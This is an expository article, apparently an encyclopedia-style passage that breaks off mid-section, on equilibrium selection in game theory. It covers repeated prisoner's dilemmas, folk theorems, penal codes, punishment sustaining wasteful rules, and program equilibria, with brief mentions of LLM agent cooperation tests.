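# Equilibrium selection when enforcement makes many outcomes stable

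## What does it mean for an outcome to be stable, and what counts as enforcement?

Equilibrium selection is the problem in game theory of explaining which stable outcome players will reach when more than one is possible. Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results also depend on what others choose. The players may be people, firms, states, animals or computer programs. An outcome is stable, in the usual sense, when no player can gain by changing their own choice while the others keep theirs.

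The selection problem is most severe when players can enforce rules on one another. Retaliation, fines, expulsion and binding contracts can keep self-interested players cooperating, but the same threats can also sustain a wasteful rule or a feud. A proof that cooperation can be stable therefore does not show whether anyone will cooperate.

### The prisoner's dilemma, played once

Two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. Each starts with 1 unit. A player who cooperates gives up 1 unit, and the other player receives 2. The payoffs are as follows, with the row player's first in each pair.

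| | Cooperate | Defect |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses these numbers to test agents built on large language models. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation around 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker supplied the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor tempts to confess.

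A player gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other player does. Defecting gives 3 instead of 2 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. So two self-interested players both defect and get 1 each, although each would get 2 if both cooperated.

The general idea of stability comes from *Equilibrium Points in n-Person Games* (Nash, 1950). A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which each player's strategy is a best reply to the others'. In the table, if both players cooperate, either can raise their payoff from 2 to 3 by defecting. If only one cooperates, that player can raise their payoff from 0 to 1 by defecting. If both defect, a player who switches to cooperating drops from 1 to 0. Mutual defection is thus the only Nash equilibrium. It is also a strict equilibrium, meaning that a player who deviates alone always does worse.

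One outcome Pareto-dominates another when every player does better in it. (Many authors require only that somebody gains and nobody loses.) Mutual cooperation Pareto-dominates mutual defection. It does not Pareto-dominate the outcome in which one player exploits the other, because the exploiter gets 3 there and would lose by the change. Pareto comparisons play no part in Nash's definition, which considers only moves that one player makes alone. Mutual defection can therefore be an equilibrium even though both players would gain by switching together.

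Manea (2016), in *Repeated Games with Perfect Monitoring*, defines the minmax payoff as the lowest payoff to which opponents can hold a player who anticipates their actions. No equilibrium can give a player less, because the player could switch to a strategy that secures the minmax payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, the worst one player can do to the other is defect, and the best reply earns 1, so the minmax payoff is 1. This is also the payoff from mutual defection, so no stable outcome can be worse for either player than mutual defection. In many other games, the minmax payoff is well below the one-shot equilibrium payoff.

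### The same game, played again and again

In a repeated game, the same players face the same choice round after round and can see what everyone did before. A strategy specifies a move for every possible history, including histories that never occur.

Players usually care less about later rounds than about the present one. The discount factor, δ, is the weight between 0 and 1 that a player puts on the next round relative to this one. It can equally stand for the probability that there will be a next round, and the mathematics barely changes. With δ = 0.8 read that way, a game lasts five rounds on average. Wolitzky (2024), in the MIT lectures *Repeated Games with Public Monitoring*, writes the value of a stream of payoffs u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on as

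(1 − δ)(u₁ + δu₂ + δ²u₃ + …).

The factor 1 − δ puts the discounted sum on the scale of a single round's payoff, so getting 2 in every round is worth 2.

The outcome depends on whether the players know when the game will end. If they know that round 100 is the last, neither has future rounds to consider, so both defect. Their choices in round 99 then can't affect round 100, so they defect there too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Defecting in every round is the only equilibrium consistent with this reasoning, but people mostly don't follow it. Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play a hundred rounds, and the pair did not defect in all of them. Commenting on the experiment, Nash distinguished games of known length from games in which another round is always possible, and described a strategy that makes cooperation an equilibrium in the latter.

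Game theorists now call that strategy grim trigger: cooperate until someone defects, then defect for ever. Suppose both players follow it. A player who keeps to the plan gets 2 in every round. A player who defects gets 3 once, and after that faces an opponent who always defects, against whom the best available payoff is 1. The two streams are worth

- 2 for cooperating;
- 3(1 − δ) + 1·δ = 3 − 2δ for defecting.

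Cooperating is at least as good as defecting when 2 ≥ 3 − 2δ, or δ ≥ 1/2. Defection gains 1 unit now and loses 1 unit in every later round, so the player gains nothing overall by defecting if they expect at least one more round on average. Defection yields 1.4 when δ = 0.8 and 2.4 when δ = 0.3, compared with 2 for cooperation. For other payoffs the condition is r + δ − 1 ≥ 0, as in *On the Emergence of Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2022), where r is the payoff from mutual cooperation on a scale that puts temptation at 1 and mutual defection at 0. In the running example, r = 1/2.

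That calculation shows that nobody wants to defect first, but not that the threat is believable. A subgame-perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium whose threats would be worth carrying out if someone triggered them; formally, the strategies have to be best replies to each other after every possible history. Grim trigger meets this condition because, once someone has defected, each player expects the other to defect for ever, and the best reply to that is to defect.

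Tit for tat, the strategy that starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, generally fails the same test. Two players using it are in Nash equilibrium when δ is at least 1/2. But if one of them defects once, the other has to retaliate, and the two then take turns exploiting each other. The retaliator gets 3, then 0, then 3 again, which is worth 3/(1 + δ), or about 1.67 when δ is 0.8. Ignoring the defection would restore cooperation at once and be worth 2. Ignoring it is the better choice for any δ above 1/2, so a self-interested player would not carry out the threat to retaliate.

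Suppose instead that both players always defect, whatever has happened. Neither player's move affects what the other will do later, so each round is a one-shot game, and cooperating means getting 0 instead of 1. Always defecting is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium at every δ, however patient the players are. *Backward Induction for Repeated Games* (2018) notes that it is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium of the finitely repeated game but one of many in the infinitely repeated game.

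When δ is at least 1/2, the repeated prisoner's dilemma has at least two stable outcomes, one worth 2 to each player and one worth 1, even without fines, courts or contracts. In this literature, the outcome worth 1 is a bad equilibrium because it is stable but leaves every player worse off than another stable outcome of the same game.

Neither grim trigger nor always defecting is strict among all possible strategies, because plans that differ only in situations nobody reaches always tie. For example, against an opponent who always defects, a player who always defects gets the same payoff as one who would start cooperating if the opponent ever did. But for δ above 1/2, any departure that changes actual play lowers the payoff of the player who makes it.

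### Stable outcomes and the outcomes players reach

The stag hunt is a simpler game that isolates the problem of selection from the complications of repetition. Two hunters can catch a stag together, or either can catch a hare alone. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives these typical payoffs.

| | Stag | Hare |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Stag** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **Hare** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If the other player hunts stag, hunting stag yields 4 and hunting hare yields 3, so neither player is tempted to cheat. If the other hunts hare, hunting stag yields 0 and hunting hare yields 3. Both hunting stag and both hunting hare are therefore strict equilibria, and both players prefer the stag equilibrium.

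The table shows that the stag outcome is stable, but whether two hunters reach it depends on what each expects of the other. A hunter does better by choosing stag only if the chance that the other will do the same is above three in four. A hunter who has no idea what to expect, and treats both choices as equally likely, should therefore choose hare, which theorists call the risk-dominant choice. If one hunter moves first and the other can see the move, the difficulty disappears, because the second will follow the first to the stag and the first knows it. The payoffs are the same in both versions, so the difficulty must come from uncertainty about what the other hunter will do. Machines have this difficulty in practice too. In tests by Tewolde and colleagues, two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-5.2, regularly failed to play stag.

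The repeated prisoner's dilemma contains a stag hunt. Take δ = 0.8 and suppose that each player considers only grim trigger and always defecting. The row player's payoffs are:

| | Other plays grim trigger | Other always defects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Grim trigger** | 2 | 0.8 |
| **Always defect** | 1.4 | 1 |

Grim trigger and always defecting are both strategies that are the best reply to themselves. Repetition removes the temptation to defect against a conditional cooperator, but each player now faces the hunters' problem of guessing what the other will do.

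Equilibrium selection can fail in two ways. In the more familiar one, the players settle together on the bad equilibrium. Both always defect, each correctly predicts what the other will do, and neither can do better by changing strategy alone.

In the other kind, each player follows a different equilibrium and all lose. Suppose Ana expects the pair to take turns, with her defecting in odd rounds while Ben cooperates, and Ben defecting in even rounds while she cooperates. Any departure from this schedule brings permanent defection. Ben is playing grim trigger. With δ at 0.8, either plan would be an equilibrium if both players followed it. In round 1 Ana defects as planned, and Ben takes it as a betrayal. In round 2 Ben defects, as Ana expected. In round 3 she expects him to cooperate, but he defects again, and both defect from then on. Ana's payoff is 1.24 and Ben's is 1.12. Although neither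 wanted to exploit the other beyond what their own rule allowed, both do worse than if they had taken turns, which would have given them 1.67 and 1.33, or both played grim trigger, which would have given them 2 each.

Such mismatches are a greater danger when players disagree about which equilibrium is best. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other and each wants the other to swerve; if both insist on their favourite equilibrium, they crash. *Equilibrium and prior selection problems in multipolar deployment* uses an infinitely repeated, asymmetric version of Chicken as its example. This game has a vast number of equilibria by the folk theorems, which show that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that gives each of them more than their minmax payoff.

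This is consistent with Nash's 1950 remark that different equilibria of a game can give the players different payoffs, except in two-person games where one side's gain is the other's loss. Later work has often neglected the question of which equilibrium players will reach. Wolitzky notes that analysts of repeated games usually work out the full set of equilibria, which is large, and sometimes implicitly assume that players coordinate on a cooperative one if it exists. That assumption may be reasonable for two firms that have a long history and can talk to each other. For strangers it needs a separate argument, because calculating the equilibria doesn't show which one they will play.

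### What counts as enforcement

An enforcement mechanism is any addition to a game that lets players make others' payoffs depend on whether they followed a rule. These are the main ones:

- **Repetition:** the same players meet again and can answer today's move tomorrow.
- **Reputation:** players change partners, but each new partner can see how they behaved with earlier ones.
- **Peer fines:** after seeing what everyone did, a player can give up some payoff in order to reduce someone else's.
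- **Exclusion:** the others refuse to deal with a player, who then loses the gains from later rounds.
- **Mediators:** players may hand their decision to a third party whose plan they know in advance, such as the one in *Mediated Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) that cooperates only when both players have committed to it.
- **Contracts:** players agree beforehand on payments that depend on what each of them does; if every defector owed the other player 2 units, cooperating would be the better choice in the running example whatever the other did.
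- **Conditional commitments:** each player makes a binding promise to cooperate provided that the other has made a matching one, an arrangement that Di Giovanni and Clifton, in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, discuss for computer agents able to inspect one another.

Repetition is the easiest of these to use because it requires no institution, but it works only if the victim can find the culprit again. Berker and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Computing Optimal Equilibria in Repeated Games with Restarts* that in a large anonymous population, a player can avoid retaliation by defecting and immediately switching partners. Reputation and exclusion are ways to prevent this escape.

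For repeated play in general, Wolitzky lists three requirements: players must be patient, they must have enough information for rewards and punishments to track what people did, and the rewards and punishments must be credible. When information is poor and players see only a noisy signal of each other's effort, a pair using grim trigger will eventually punish an offence that nobody committed, and the punishment never ends. In Wolitzky's example, the value of the relationship falls towards that of permanent shirking as the players become more patient, because almost all of the future they care about comes after the first false alarm.

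Tewolde and colleagues prove a theorem that covers four of the mechanisms. If a game has a Nash equilibrium and another outcome that gives every player a higher payoff, players can obtain those higher payoffs in a subgame-perfect equilibrium when they have mediators or contracts. They can also do so under repetition, or under reputation with sufficiently detailed records, if the game is likely enough to continue. Each of the four mechanisms can therefore make mutual cooperation stable in the prisoner's dilemma. The theorem does not exclude worse equilibria. Tewolde and colleagues note that in their dilemmas it is always an equilibrium for everyone to defect throughout and reject any contract.

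## Why does the power to punish add bad stable outcomes along with good ones?

Mutual defection is stable in the prisoner's dilemma without enforcement, and it remains stable when enforcement is added. Enforcement can also create stable outcomes that leave every player worse off than mutual defection. A threat gives a player a reason to follow a rule. The strength of that reason depends on the size of the threat and how much the player gives up by complying, and hardly at all on whether the rule benefits anyone.

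The folk theorems make this precise. They got their name because game theorists knew the original one in the 1950s, although nobody had published it. Roughly, if an outcome gives every player more than their minmax payoff, sufficiently patient players can sustain it as a Nash equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. Later theorems replaced Nash equilibrium with subgame perfection, though a general version for players who discount the future did not appear until 1986.

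### The original theorem

The theorem covers feasible payoffs, which are those that players can get from one combination of moves or by averaging over several. In the running example, 2 each is feasible because both players can cooperate. A payoff of 1.5 each is also feasible, because the players get it on average if they toss a coin in every round to decide who exploits whom. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, let players use such a public coin, and note that players without one can approximate the same payoffs by taking turns.

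Their proof of the original theorem starts with a feasible payoff vᵢ for each player i that is above the player's minmax payoff mᵢ. Let bᵢ be the highest payoff player i can get in any single round.

1. Everyone makes the moves that produce the chosen payoffs. If one player departs from them, the others hold that player to mᵢ in every later round. (If several depart at once, everyone ignores it.)
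2. A player who keeps to the rule gets vᵢ.
3. A player who departs gets at most bᵢ in that round and at most mᵢ in each round after it, which is worth (1 − δ)bᵢ + δmᵢ.
4. Keeping to the rule is therefore at least as good whenever δ ≥ (bᵢ − vᵢ)/(bᵢ − mᵢ).
5. Since vᵢ is above mᵢ, this fraction is less than 1, so some discount factors below 1 satisfy the condition. The largest of the players' fractions gives a δ that is high enough for all of them.

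In the prisoner's dilemma, b is 3, v is 2 and m is 1, so the fraction is 1/2, which gives the same condition as for grim trigger. The proof requires only that the chosen payoffs exceed the minmax payoffs. An arrangement worth 1.01 to each player can therefore be stable, as can one worth 2, though δ must then be at least 0.995 for the arrangement worth 1.01.

### Threats that players would carry out

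The strategies in the proof are a Nash equilibrium, but the threat behind them may not be credible. Holding someone to their minmax payoff for ever may hurt the punishers, who would then prefer to stop. This problem doesn't arise in the prisoner's dilemma, where players punish by defecting, which a self-interested player wants to do anyway.

James Friedman avoided the problem in 1971 by using a milder punishment. If anyone deviates, the players switch to a Nash equilibrium of the one-shot game and stay there. This threat is always credible, for the same reason that always defecting is subgame perfect in the prisoner's dilemma. Modica's *Notes for Repeated Games* (2025) proves this for any one-shot equilibrium. Friedman wrote only about Nash equilibria of the repeated game, but Fudenberg and Maskin observe that his strategies are also subgame perfect. Grim trigger is the best-known example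 of such a strategy.

Friedman's threat, a return to a one-shot equilibrium, is mild, and this limits what his theorem can prove. The theorem covers outcomes that give everyone more than some one-shot equilibrium, but not outcomes between that equilibrium and the minmax payoffs. So it produces no equilibrium worse than the one-shot equilibrium the players started from. If all threats took this form, adding a costly fine to the prisoner's dilemma would change nothing, because nobody pays for a fine in a one-shot equilibrium.

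Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, removed this limit in the 1970s for players who do not discount the future. In their construction, the others hold an offender to the minmax payoff just long enough to wipe out the gain from the offence, and then everyone returns to the rule. Anyone who fails to help with the punishment becomes the next target (second-order punishment), anyone who fails to punish that player becomes the target after that (third-order punishment), and so on without end. Every feasible outcome that gives every player more than their minmax payoff is then a subgame-perfect equilibrium.

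Real players do discount, and Fudenberg and Maskin show that the construction can then break down. In one of their examples, a player who punishes gets −2 in each round while the offender gets 0, so the punisher will continue only under threat of a longer punishment. Whoever administers that longer punishment must in turn be threatened with a still longer one. The punishments can lengthen without limit if players don't discount, but if they do, a punishment of a thousand rounds is barely worse than one of five hundred, because players give almost no weight to rounds so far away. Each successive punishment requires a higher δ than the one before it, and no δ below 1 is high enough for all of them.

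Fudenberg and Maskin solved this problem for two players. After any departure from the rule, the players hold each other to their minmax payoffs for a fixed number of rounds and then return to the rule. If either departs during the punishment, the count starts again. Punishments don't escalate, because the same one applies to the original offence and to shirking. Players go along with their own punishment because that ends it soonest. Fudenberg and Maskin used this scheme to prove that in any two-player game, every feasible outcome that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome once δ is close enough to 1.

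### Three or more players

Mutual punishment may be impossible with three players, because the moves Ana and Ben use to hold down Carla's payoff may not be the ones Ben and Carla need to hold down Ana's. Fudenberg and Maskin give an example in which the theorem fails. Three players each choose one of two options. Each gets 1 if all three choices match and 0 otherwise. Any two players can hold the third to 0 by choosing differently from each other, so the minmax payoff is 0. Yet no subgame-perfect equilibrium gives a player less than 1/4, however patient the players are.

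However the three players randomise, at least two of them each choose the same option with probability at least 1/2. The third can choose that option too and match them both with probability at least 1/4, so some player can always get at least 1/4 today by departing from the plan. Let w be the payoff in the worst equilibrium. Departing is worth at least (1 − δ)/4 + δw. Since no player can gain by departing from an equilibrium, w ≥ (1 − δ)/4 + δw, which gives w ≥ 1/4.

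The problem in the example is that all three players always get the same payoff, so they cannot punish an offender without hurting themselves equally, or reward the punishers without rewarding the offender too. Fudenberg and Maskin rule out such cases by requiring the set of feasible payoffs to have as many dimensions as there are players. In the example, the set has only one dimension because the three payoffs are always equal. When the condition holds, the players can adjust each person's payoff separately. They keep the offender's payoff low for a set number of rounds, then move permanently to an outcome that gives everyone except the offender a small bonus. A player who fails to carry out the punishment loses the bonus and becomes the next target.

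Fudenberg and Maskin call the games that fail the condition "quite degenerate", so the theorem holds for most games, whatever the number of players. Their follow-up, *Nash and Perfect Equilibria of Discounted Repeated Games* (1990), gives conditions under which the Nash and subgame-perfect equilibrium payoffs are identical above a computable discount factor. Requiring threats to be credible then excludes no Nash equilibrium payoffs.

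Many outcomes can also remain stable when the players know which round is last. Two players who are certain of each other's motives defect in every round of a finitely repeated prisoner's dilemma. But suppose each player has a small chance of being a "crazy" type who follows some rule as long as everyone else has, and reverts to the one-shot equilibrium after any breach. Early in a long game, an ordinary player does better by imitating the crazy type than by breaking the rule and losing its benefits in the many rounds that remain. Using more elaborate crazy types, Fudenberg and Maskin show that a long finite game can approximately sustain every outcome of the infinite two-player game that gives both players more than their minmax payoffs. Which outcome the players reach depends on which crazy type they suspect each other of being, so the selection problem remains, as a question about beliefs.

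### Penal codes

Fudenberg and Maskin took the idea of a punishment that does not depend on the history of offences from Dilip Abreu, whose paper came out two years after theirs. Abreu's *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting* (1988) treats a strategy profile as a rule plus a penal code. The rule is a path of play, with one set of moves for each round. The penal code specifies another path to follow after every possible departure, including a departure from a punishment under way.

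Abreu proved that players gain nothing from a penal code that varies a player's punishment with the offence. Any path that is a subgame-perfect equilibrium outcome in pure strategies is also the outcome of a simple profile, in which each player has one punishment path that follows any departure by that player. The same path follows whether the departure is large or small, a first or repeat offence, or shirking in somebody else's punishment. For n players this takes n + 1 paths, one for the rule itself and one for each player's punishment.

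The power to punish adds bad stable outcomes because, with discounting, each player has a worst subgame-perfect equilibrium. If the players respond to every offence by starting the offender's worst equilibrium, they deter everything that any credible threat could deter, so they don't need to "make the punishment fit the crime". Abreu calls a collection of these equilibria an optimal penal code. If an offender resists the punishment, the players restart it from the beginning.

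Punishments of this kind are often short. A few very bad rounds followed by a return to the rule can deter as well as many moderately bad ones, and the prospect of that return gives everyone a reason to endure the bad rounds. Economists call this pattern the stick and the carrot.

### A fine that supports cooperation

Add a fine to the running prisoner's dilemma. In each round, at the same time as choosing whether to cooperate or defect, a player may pay 1 unit to take 3 units from the other. Because the choices are simultaneous, a fine can only respond to what happened in earlier rounds. The row player's payoffs against the three moves that matter here are:

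| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other defects and fines |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Cooperate** | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 1 | −2 |
| **Cooperate and fine** | 1 | −1 | −4 |
| **Defect and fine** | 2 | 0 | −3 |

If the game is played once, its equilibrium is the same as before. Defecting without fining is each player's best move whatever the other does, so both do that and get 1. But a player can now hurt the other most by defecting and fining. The other player then earns −2 at best, so the minmax payoff has fallen from 1 to −2.

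Under one penal code, both players cooperate and neither fines the other. If either departs from that, both defect and fine each other in the next round, getting −3 each, and then go back to cooperating. If either departs during the round of fines, they repeat that round.

To check that the code is subgame perfect, we only need to consider departures that last a single round. If a longer plan of departures were profitable, some finite plan would be too, because discounting makes the distant rounds negligible. We could then work backwards from the last departure in that finite plan and find at least one that is profitable on its own.

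There are two situations to check.

- **In a round of cooperation**, keeping to the code yields 2. The alternatives yield 3 (defect), 1 (cooperate and fine) and 2 (defect and fine). Defecting is the only temptation, and it gains 1. In the next round the player gets −3 instead of 2, a loss of 5. After that the two paths are the same. The departure does not pay if 5δ ≥ 1.
- **In a round of fines**, keeping to the code yields −3. The alternatives yield −2 (defect without fining), −3 (cooperate without fining) and −4 (cooperate and fine). A player who saves the cost of the fine gains 1, and then faces another round of −3 where there would have been a 2. This does not pay if 5δ ≥ 1.

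Both conditions require δ ≥ 0.2, compared with 0.5 for grim trigger. At δ = 0.3, which is too low for grim trigger, a defector now gains 1 and loses the equivalent of 1.5.

No other penal code could lower the threshold further. At δ = 0.2 the punishment, including the return to cooperation, is worth 0.8 × (−3) + 0.2 × 2 = −2. This is the minmax payoff, so no equilibrium can give a player less.

The code is also more forgiving than grim trigger. If a player defects by mistake, each player loses 5 units in the next round and then cooperation resumes, whereas under grim trigger it never resumes. However, such a code restores any rule after a mistake, including a bad one.

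### The same fine in the service of a useless ritual

Suppose each player can also perform a ritual that lowers their own payoff by r units and benefits nobody, such as filling in a form that no one reads. The rule is now that each player defects, performs the ritual and does not fine the other, which leaves each with 1 − r in every round. The penal code is the same one that supported cooperation. After any departure from the rule, both players defect and fine each other for one round, without the ritual, and then return to the rule. If either departs during the punishment round, they repeat it.

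- **In a round of the ritual**, the best departure is to defect and skip it, for a payoff of 1. Cooperating would yield 0, fining would cost 1 more in either case, and performing the ritual alongside any of these would cost r as well. Skipping gains r. In the next round the player gets −3 instead of 1 − r, a loss of 4 − r. The departure does not pay if δ(4 − r) ≥ r.
- **In a round of fines**, the best departure is again to defect without fining, which gains 1. The fines are repeated when the ritual would otherwise have resumed, and that also loses 4 − r. Performing the ritual during the fines only adds to the player's costs. The departure does not pay if δ(4 − r) ≥ 1.

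So the ritual is stable when δ(4 − r) is at least as large as both 1 and r. With δ = 0.9 and r = 1.5, each player gets −0.5 per round. A player who skips the ritual saves 1.5 now but loses 0.9 × 2.5 = 2.25 afterwards, so neither player skips it. Refusing to fine saves only 1 and leads to the same loss of 2.25. The largest r that this code can support at δ = 0.9 is about 1.89, which leaves each player with about −0.89 per round. Without the option to fine, every equilibrium would be worth at least 1 to each player.

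Longer punishments support worse rituals. With two rounds of mutual fines instead of one, r can rise to about 2.52, and with three rounds to about 2.63, which leaves each player with −1.63. The limit for any code at this δ is 2.7, because a player who skips the ritual gets 1 unit now and can secure at least −2 per round afterward, a discounted average of −1.7 per round. As δ approaches 1, the limit approaches 3 and the players' payoffs approach the minmax payoff of −2, which is consistent with the folk theorem. The same logic applies to larger groups, and to a thought experiment in which a hundred prisoners, each with a thermostat, keep their shared prison at 99 degrees.

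Some waste is possible even without fines. At δ = 0.9, grim trigger can support a ritual that lowers each player's payoff from mutual cooperation by up to 0.8, since the players still get 1.2 and would fall to 1 if they broke the rule. But the loss cannot exceed what the players gain from cooperating, because each of them can always defect instead. Fines remove this limit because a player who defects can then be fined.

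The power to punish can also support exploitation. Suppose the rule is that Ben always cooperates and Ana always defects, so that Ben gets 0 and Ana gets 3 each round. Any departure from the rule, including a refusal to fine, leads to one round of mutual fines. If Ben defects, he gains 1 but then gets −3 instead of 0 in the next round. Refusing to fine brings him the same gain and the same loss, so he complies whenever δ is at least 1/3. Ana has nothing to gain by departing during ordinary play, and if she refuses to fine, she loses 6 in the next round. Ana does better in this equilibrium than in any other outcome, but Ben gets less than the minimum of 1 he would get in any equilibrium of the original game.

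Nobody ever pays a fine in any of these equilibria, so an observer would see no coercion. They would see two people cooperating, two people filling in useless forms, or one person serving the other.

### Patience, floors and ceilings

A harsher punishment lowers m in the fraction from the folk theorem's proof, (b − v)/(b − m). This enlarges the denominator, so players need less patience to sustain cooperation. It also lowers the minimum that v must exceed, so more outcomes qualify. The table shows both effects for fines of different sizes, where each fine costs the punisher 1 unit and the punishment is one round of mutual fines. The last column gives each player's payoff under mutual defection plus the most burdensome ritual that such a code can add.

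| Damage done by the fine | Lowest δ for cooperation | Minmax payoff | Best equal payoff | Payoff under the costliest ritual at δ = 0.9 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No fine | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | no ritual is stable |
| 1 | 0.33 | 0 | 2 | 0.11 |
| 3 | 0.2 | −2 | 2 | −0.89 |
| 6 | 0.125 | −5 | 2 | −2.32 |

A fine can only destroy value, so no fine of any size can raise the best equal payoff above 2 each. How much the fine helps the two players therefore depends on how patient they already are. If δ is 0.3, they cannot sustain mutual cooperation without it. If δ is 0.9, they could already get 2 each by playing grim trigger, and no new equilibrium with equal payoffs gives them more.

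Patient players should not necessarily expect to do worse once they can fine each other. Mutual defection was already possible without fines, and having more equilibria doesn't determine how often players end up in the worse ones. A stronger threat might even make the good equilibrium more likely, by making each player surer that the other won't defect. The folk theorems don't establish how likely players are to reach any particular equilibrium.

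### Boyd and Richerson: cooperation "or anything else"

The players in a folk theorem anticipate each other's strategies and choose best replies. In 1992, the anthropologist Robert Boyd and the ecologist Peter Richerson reached much the same conclusion without assuming such foresight. In their evolutionary model, members of a group interact repeatedly and can give up some of their own payoff to punish one another, and strategies with higher payoffs become more common. They summarized the result in their title, *Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups*.

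They considered two kinds of punisher. One kind cooperates and punishes free riders, who may then start to cooperate. Krasnow, Delton and colleagues (2015), in *Group Cooperation without Group Selection*, explain that if these punishers lose more by punishing than they gain from it, selection removes both punishment and cooperation. If the extra cooperation makes up for the loss over time, the population settles into a mixture. Rare punishers do well because they turn free riders into contributors. Once punishers are common, people who cooperate without punishing do better still, because they get the same benefits without the losses. As these people spread, free riders can spread too. As Henrich and Boyd (2001) summarise, punishers cannot rise above a modest share of the population even where punishing benefits them.

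Boyd and Richerson's other kind of punisher is the moralist, who follows the rule and punishes both those who break it and those who fail to punish. They found that if being punished is harmful enough, moralists are evolutionarily stable, meaning that when nearly everyone is a moralist, no rare alternative can spread. This solves the problem of cooperators who leave the punishing to others, because moralists punish them too.

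A simplified calculation shows why "anything else" follows. Suppose a group of n moralists has a rule that each member must perform some act at a cost of c. Punishing someone costs k, and each punishment takes p from its target. A member who skips the act saves c but loses (n − 1)p because all the others punish him. A member who performs the act but refuses to punish an offender saves k and also loses (n − 1)p. Neither gains by breaking the rule if (n − 1)p is greater than both c and k. This condition doesn't depend on whether the act benefits the group. If the act produces a benefit b that the group shares equally, a member who skips it also loses b/n, which makes the rule slightly easier to maintain. The effect is minor in a large group, where b/n is small and the combined punishment is large.

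These two inequalities closely resemble the two conditions for the ritual. In both models, members must prefer following the rule to being punished, and must prefer punishing to being punished for not doing so. The evolutionary model also needs occasional mistakes. If nobody ever broke the rule, members who would never punish would do as well as moralists and could slowly become common, until there was no real threat of punishment. Occasional violations reveal who fails to punish, which keeps the threat credible.

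A rule's stability against rare invaders also doesn't explain how the rule began. A lone moralist in a group of n where everyone else breaks the rule would lose (n − 1)k in payoff each round by punishing the others, and might be punished for it. The model therefore has stable states both with and without the rule, for many different rules. To explain why cooperative rules should be common, some theorists argue that cooperative groups outlast others when groups compete.

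Krasnow and colleagues think the field moved to this conclusion too quickly. They question whether real people punish those who fail to punish, and they suspect that Boyd and Richerson built the moralist model because they did not trust the more modest result of their other model. Krasnow and colleagues' own simulations use no second-order punishment. Agents in groups of 5 to 25 punish free riders with a probability that evolves over 10,000 generations, and a punished agent cooperates in future whenever its punisher is present. Under these assumptions, punishment and cooperation evolved together, even in fairly large groups, because punishers benefited from the cooperation they induced.

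Their objection shows that the result depends on people who punish because they would otherwise be punished themselves, as in the penal code of the fine example. If people punish only when the target's better behaviour will repay them, nobody will enforce a useless ritual, since nobody profits from making others perform it. The simulations cannot settle whether bad rules disappear without second-order punishment, though, because Krasnow and colleagues did not allow their agents to punish cooperators. They acknowledge that such punishment can change the dynamics and leave it to future work. A 2019 review, *Punishment*, notes that although punishment can in theory stabilise any behaviour, researchers on the evolution of cooperation have likewise mostly studied its power to promote cooperation.

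## Do mediators, contracts and programs that read each other avoid the problem?

Programs, mediators and contracts bind players before anyone moves, so, unlike repetition, they can make cooperation stable in a game played once. Most of them leave mutual defection stable too, and several can sustain outcomes worse than mutual defection. A few designs make only efficient outcomes stable, under strong assumptions.

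Xiong (2018), in *Commitment Design*, defines two standards for such devices. A device partially implements a goal, such as Pareto efficiency, if every game the designer has in mind has at least one subgame-perfect equilibrium that achieves it. It fully implements the goal if every subgame-perfect equilibrium of those games achieves it. Folk theorems meet only the weaker standard, because they show that a good equilibrium exists among many others. Peleg and Procaccia, who study mediators, use a stricter version of full implementation, in which every equilibrium outcome must be socially optimal and every socially optimal outcome must be an equilibrium outcome.

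### Programs that read each other

In Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004), players submit computer programs instead of moves. Each program can read the text of the others before it outputs a move. A program equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium in the choice of programs. For the prisoner's dilemma, both players submit this rule:

*If the other program has the same text as mine, cooperate. If not, defect.*

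Two copies of the program cooperate, so each player gets 2. A player who submits anything else faces defection and gets at most 1. Patience and the credibility of the threat don't matter, because the program carries out the threat automatically.

Tennenholtz extends the idea to any finite game. The program contains each player's part in some target outcome and, for every player, the moves the others can use to hold that player to their minmax payoff. Each copy plays its part in the target if all the texts match, but if one player's text differs, the other copies punish that player. Tennenholtz proves that program equilibria can produce any payoffs that players could get by randomising independently, as long as nobody gets less than their minmax payoff.

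The same program can therefore sustain much worse targets. If two copies cooperate with probability 0.01 instead of always, each player gets 1.01, and a player who submits a different program still gets at most 1. The target can also be unequal. If Ana's copy always cooperates and Ben's cooperates half the time, Ana gets 1 and Ben gets 2.5. Ana can't do better by changing her program, because Ben's program would then defect.

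Fines also make worse outcomes possible when programs read each other. In the earlier game with fines, suppose a useless ritual lowers a player's payoff by r. Both players submit a program that defects and performs the ritual if it meets a copy of itself, and otherwise defects and fines. Each gets 1 − r, while a player who submits something else gets at most −2, so the ritual is stable for any r up to 3. In repeated play, the limit on r approaches 3 only as δ approaches 1.

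### Proofs and simulations instead of copies

Programs that cooperate only with copies of themselves will defect against each other if their texts differ by even a space, so two players who write the same rule separately can fail to cooperate. Later researchers replaced the comparison of texts with tests of what the other program will do.

DupocBot ("defect unless proof of cooperation") searches for a formal proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. It never cooperates with a defector, because a sound proof system proves only true statements. Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) use DupocBot as their main example of a proof-based program in *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*.

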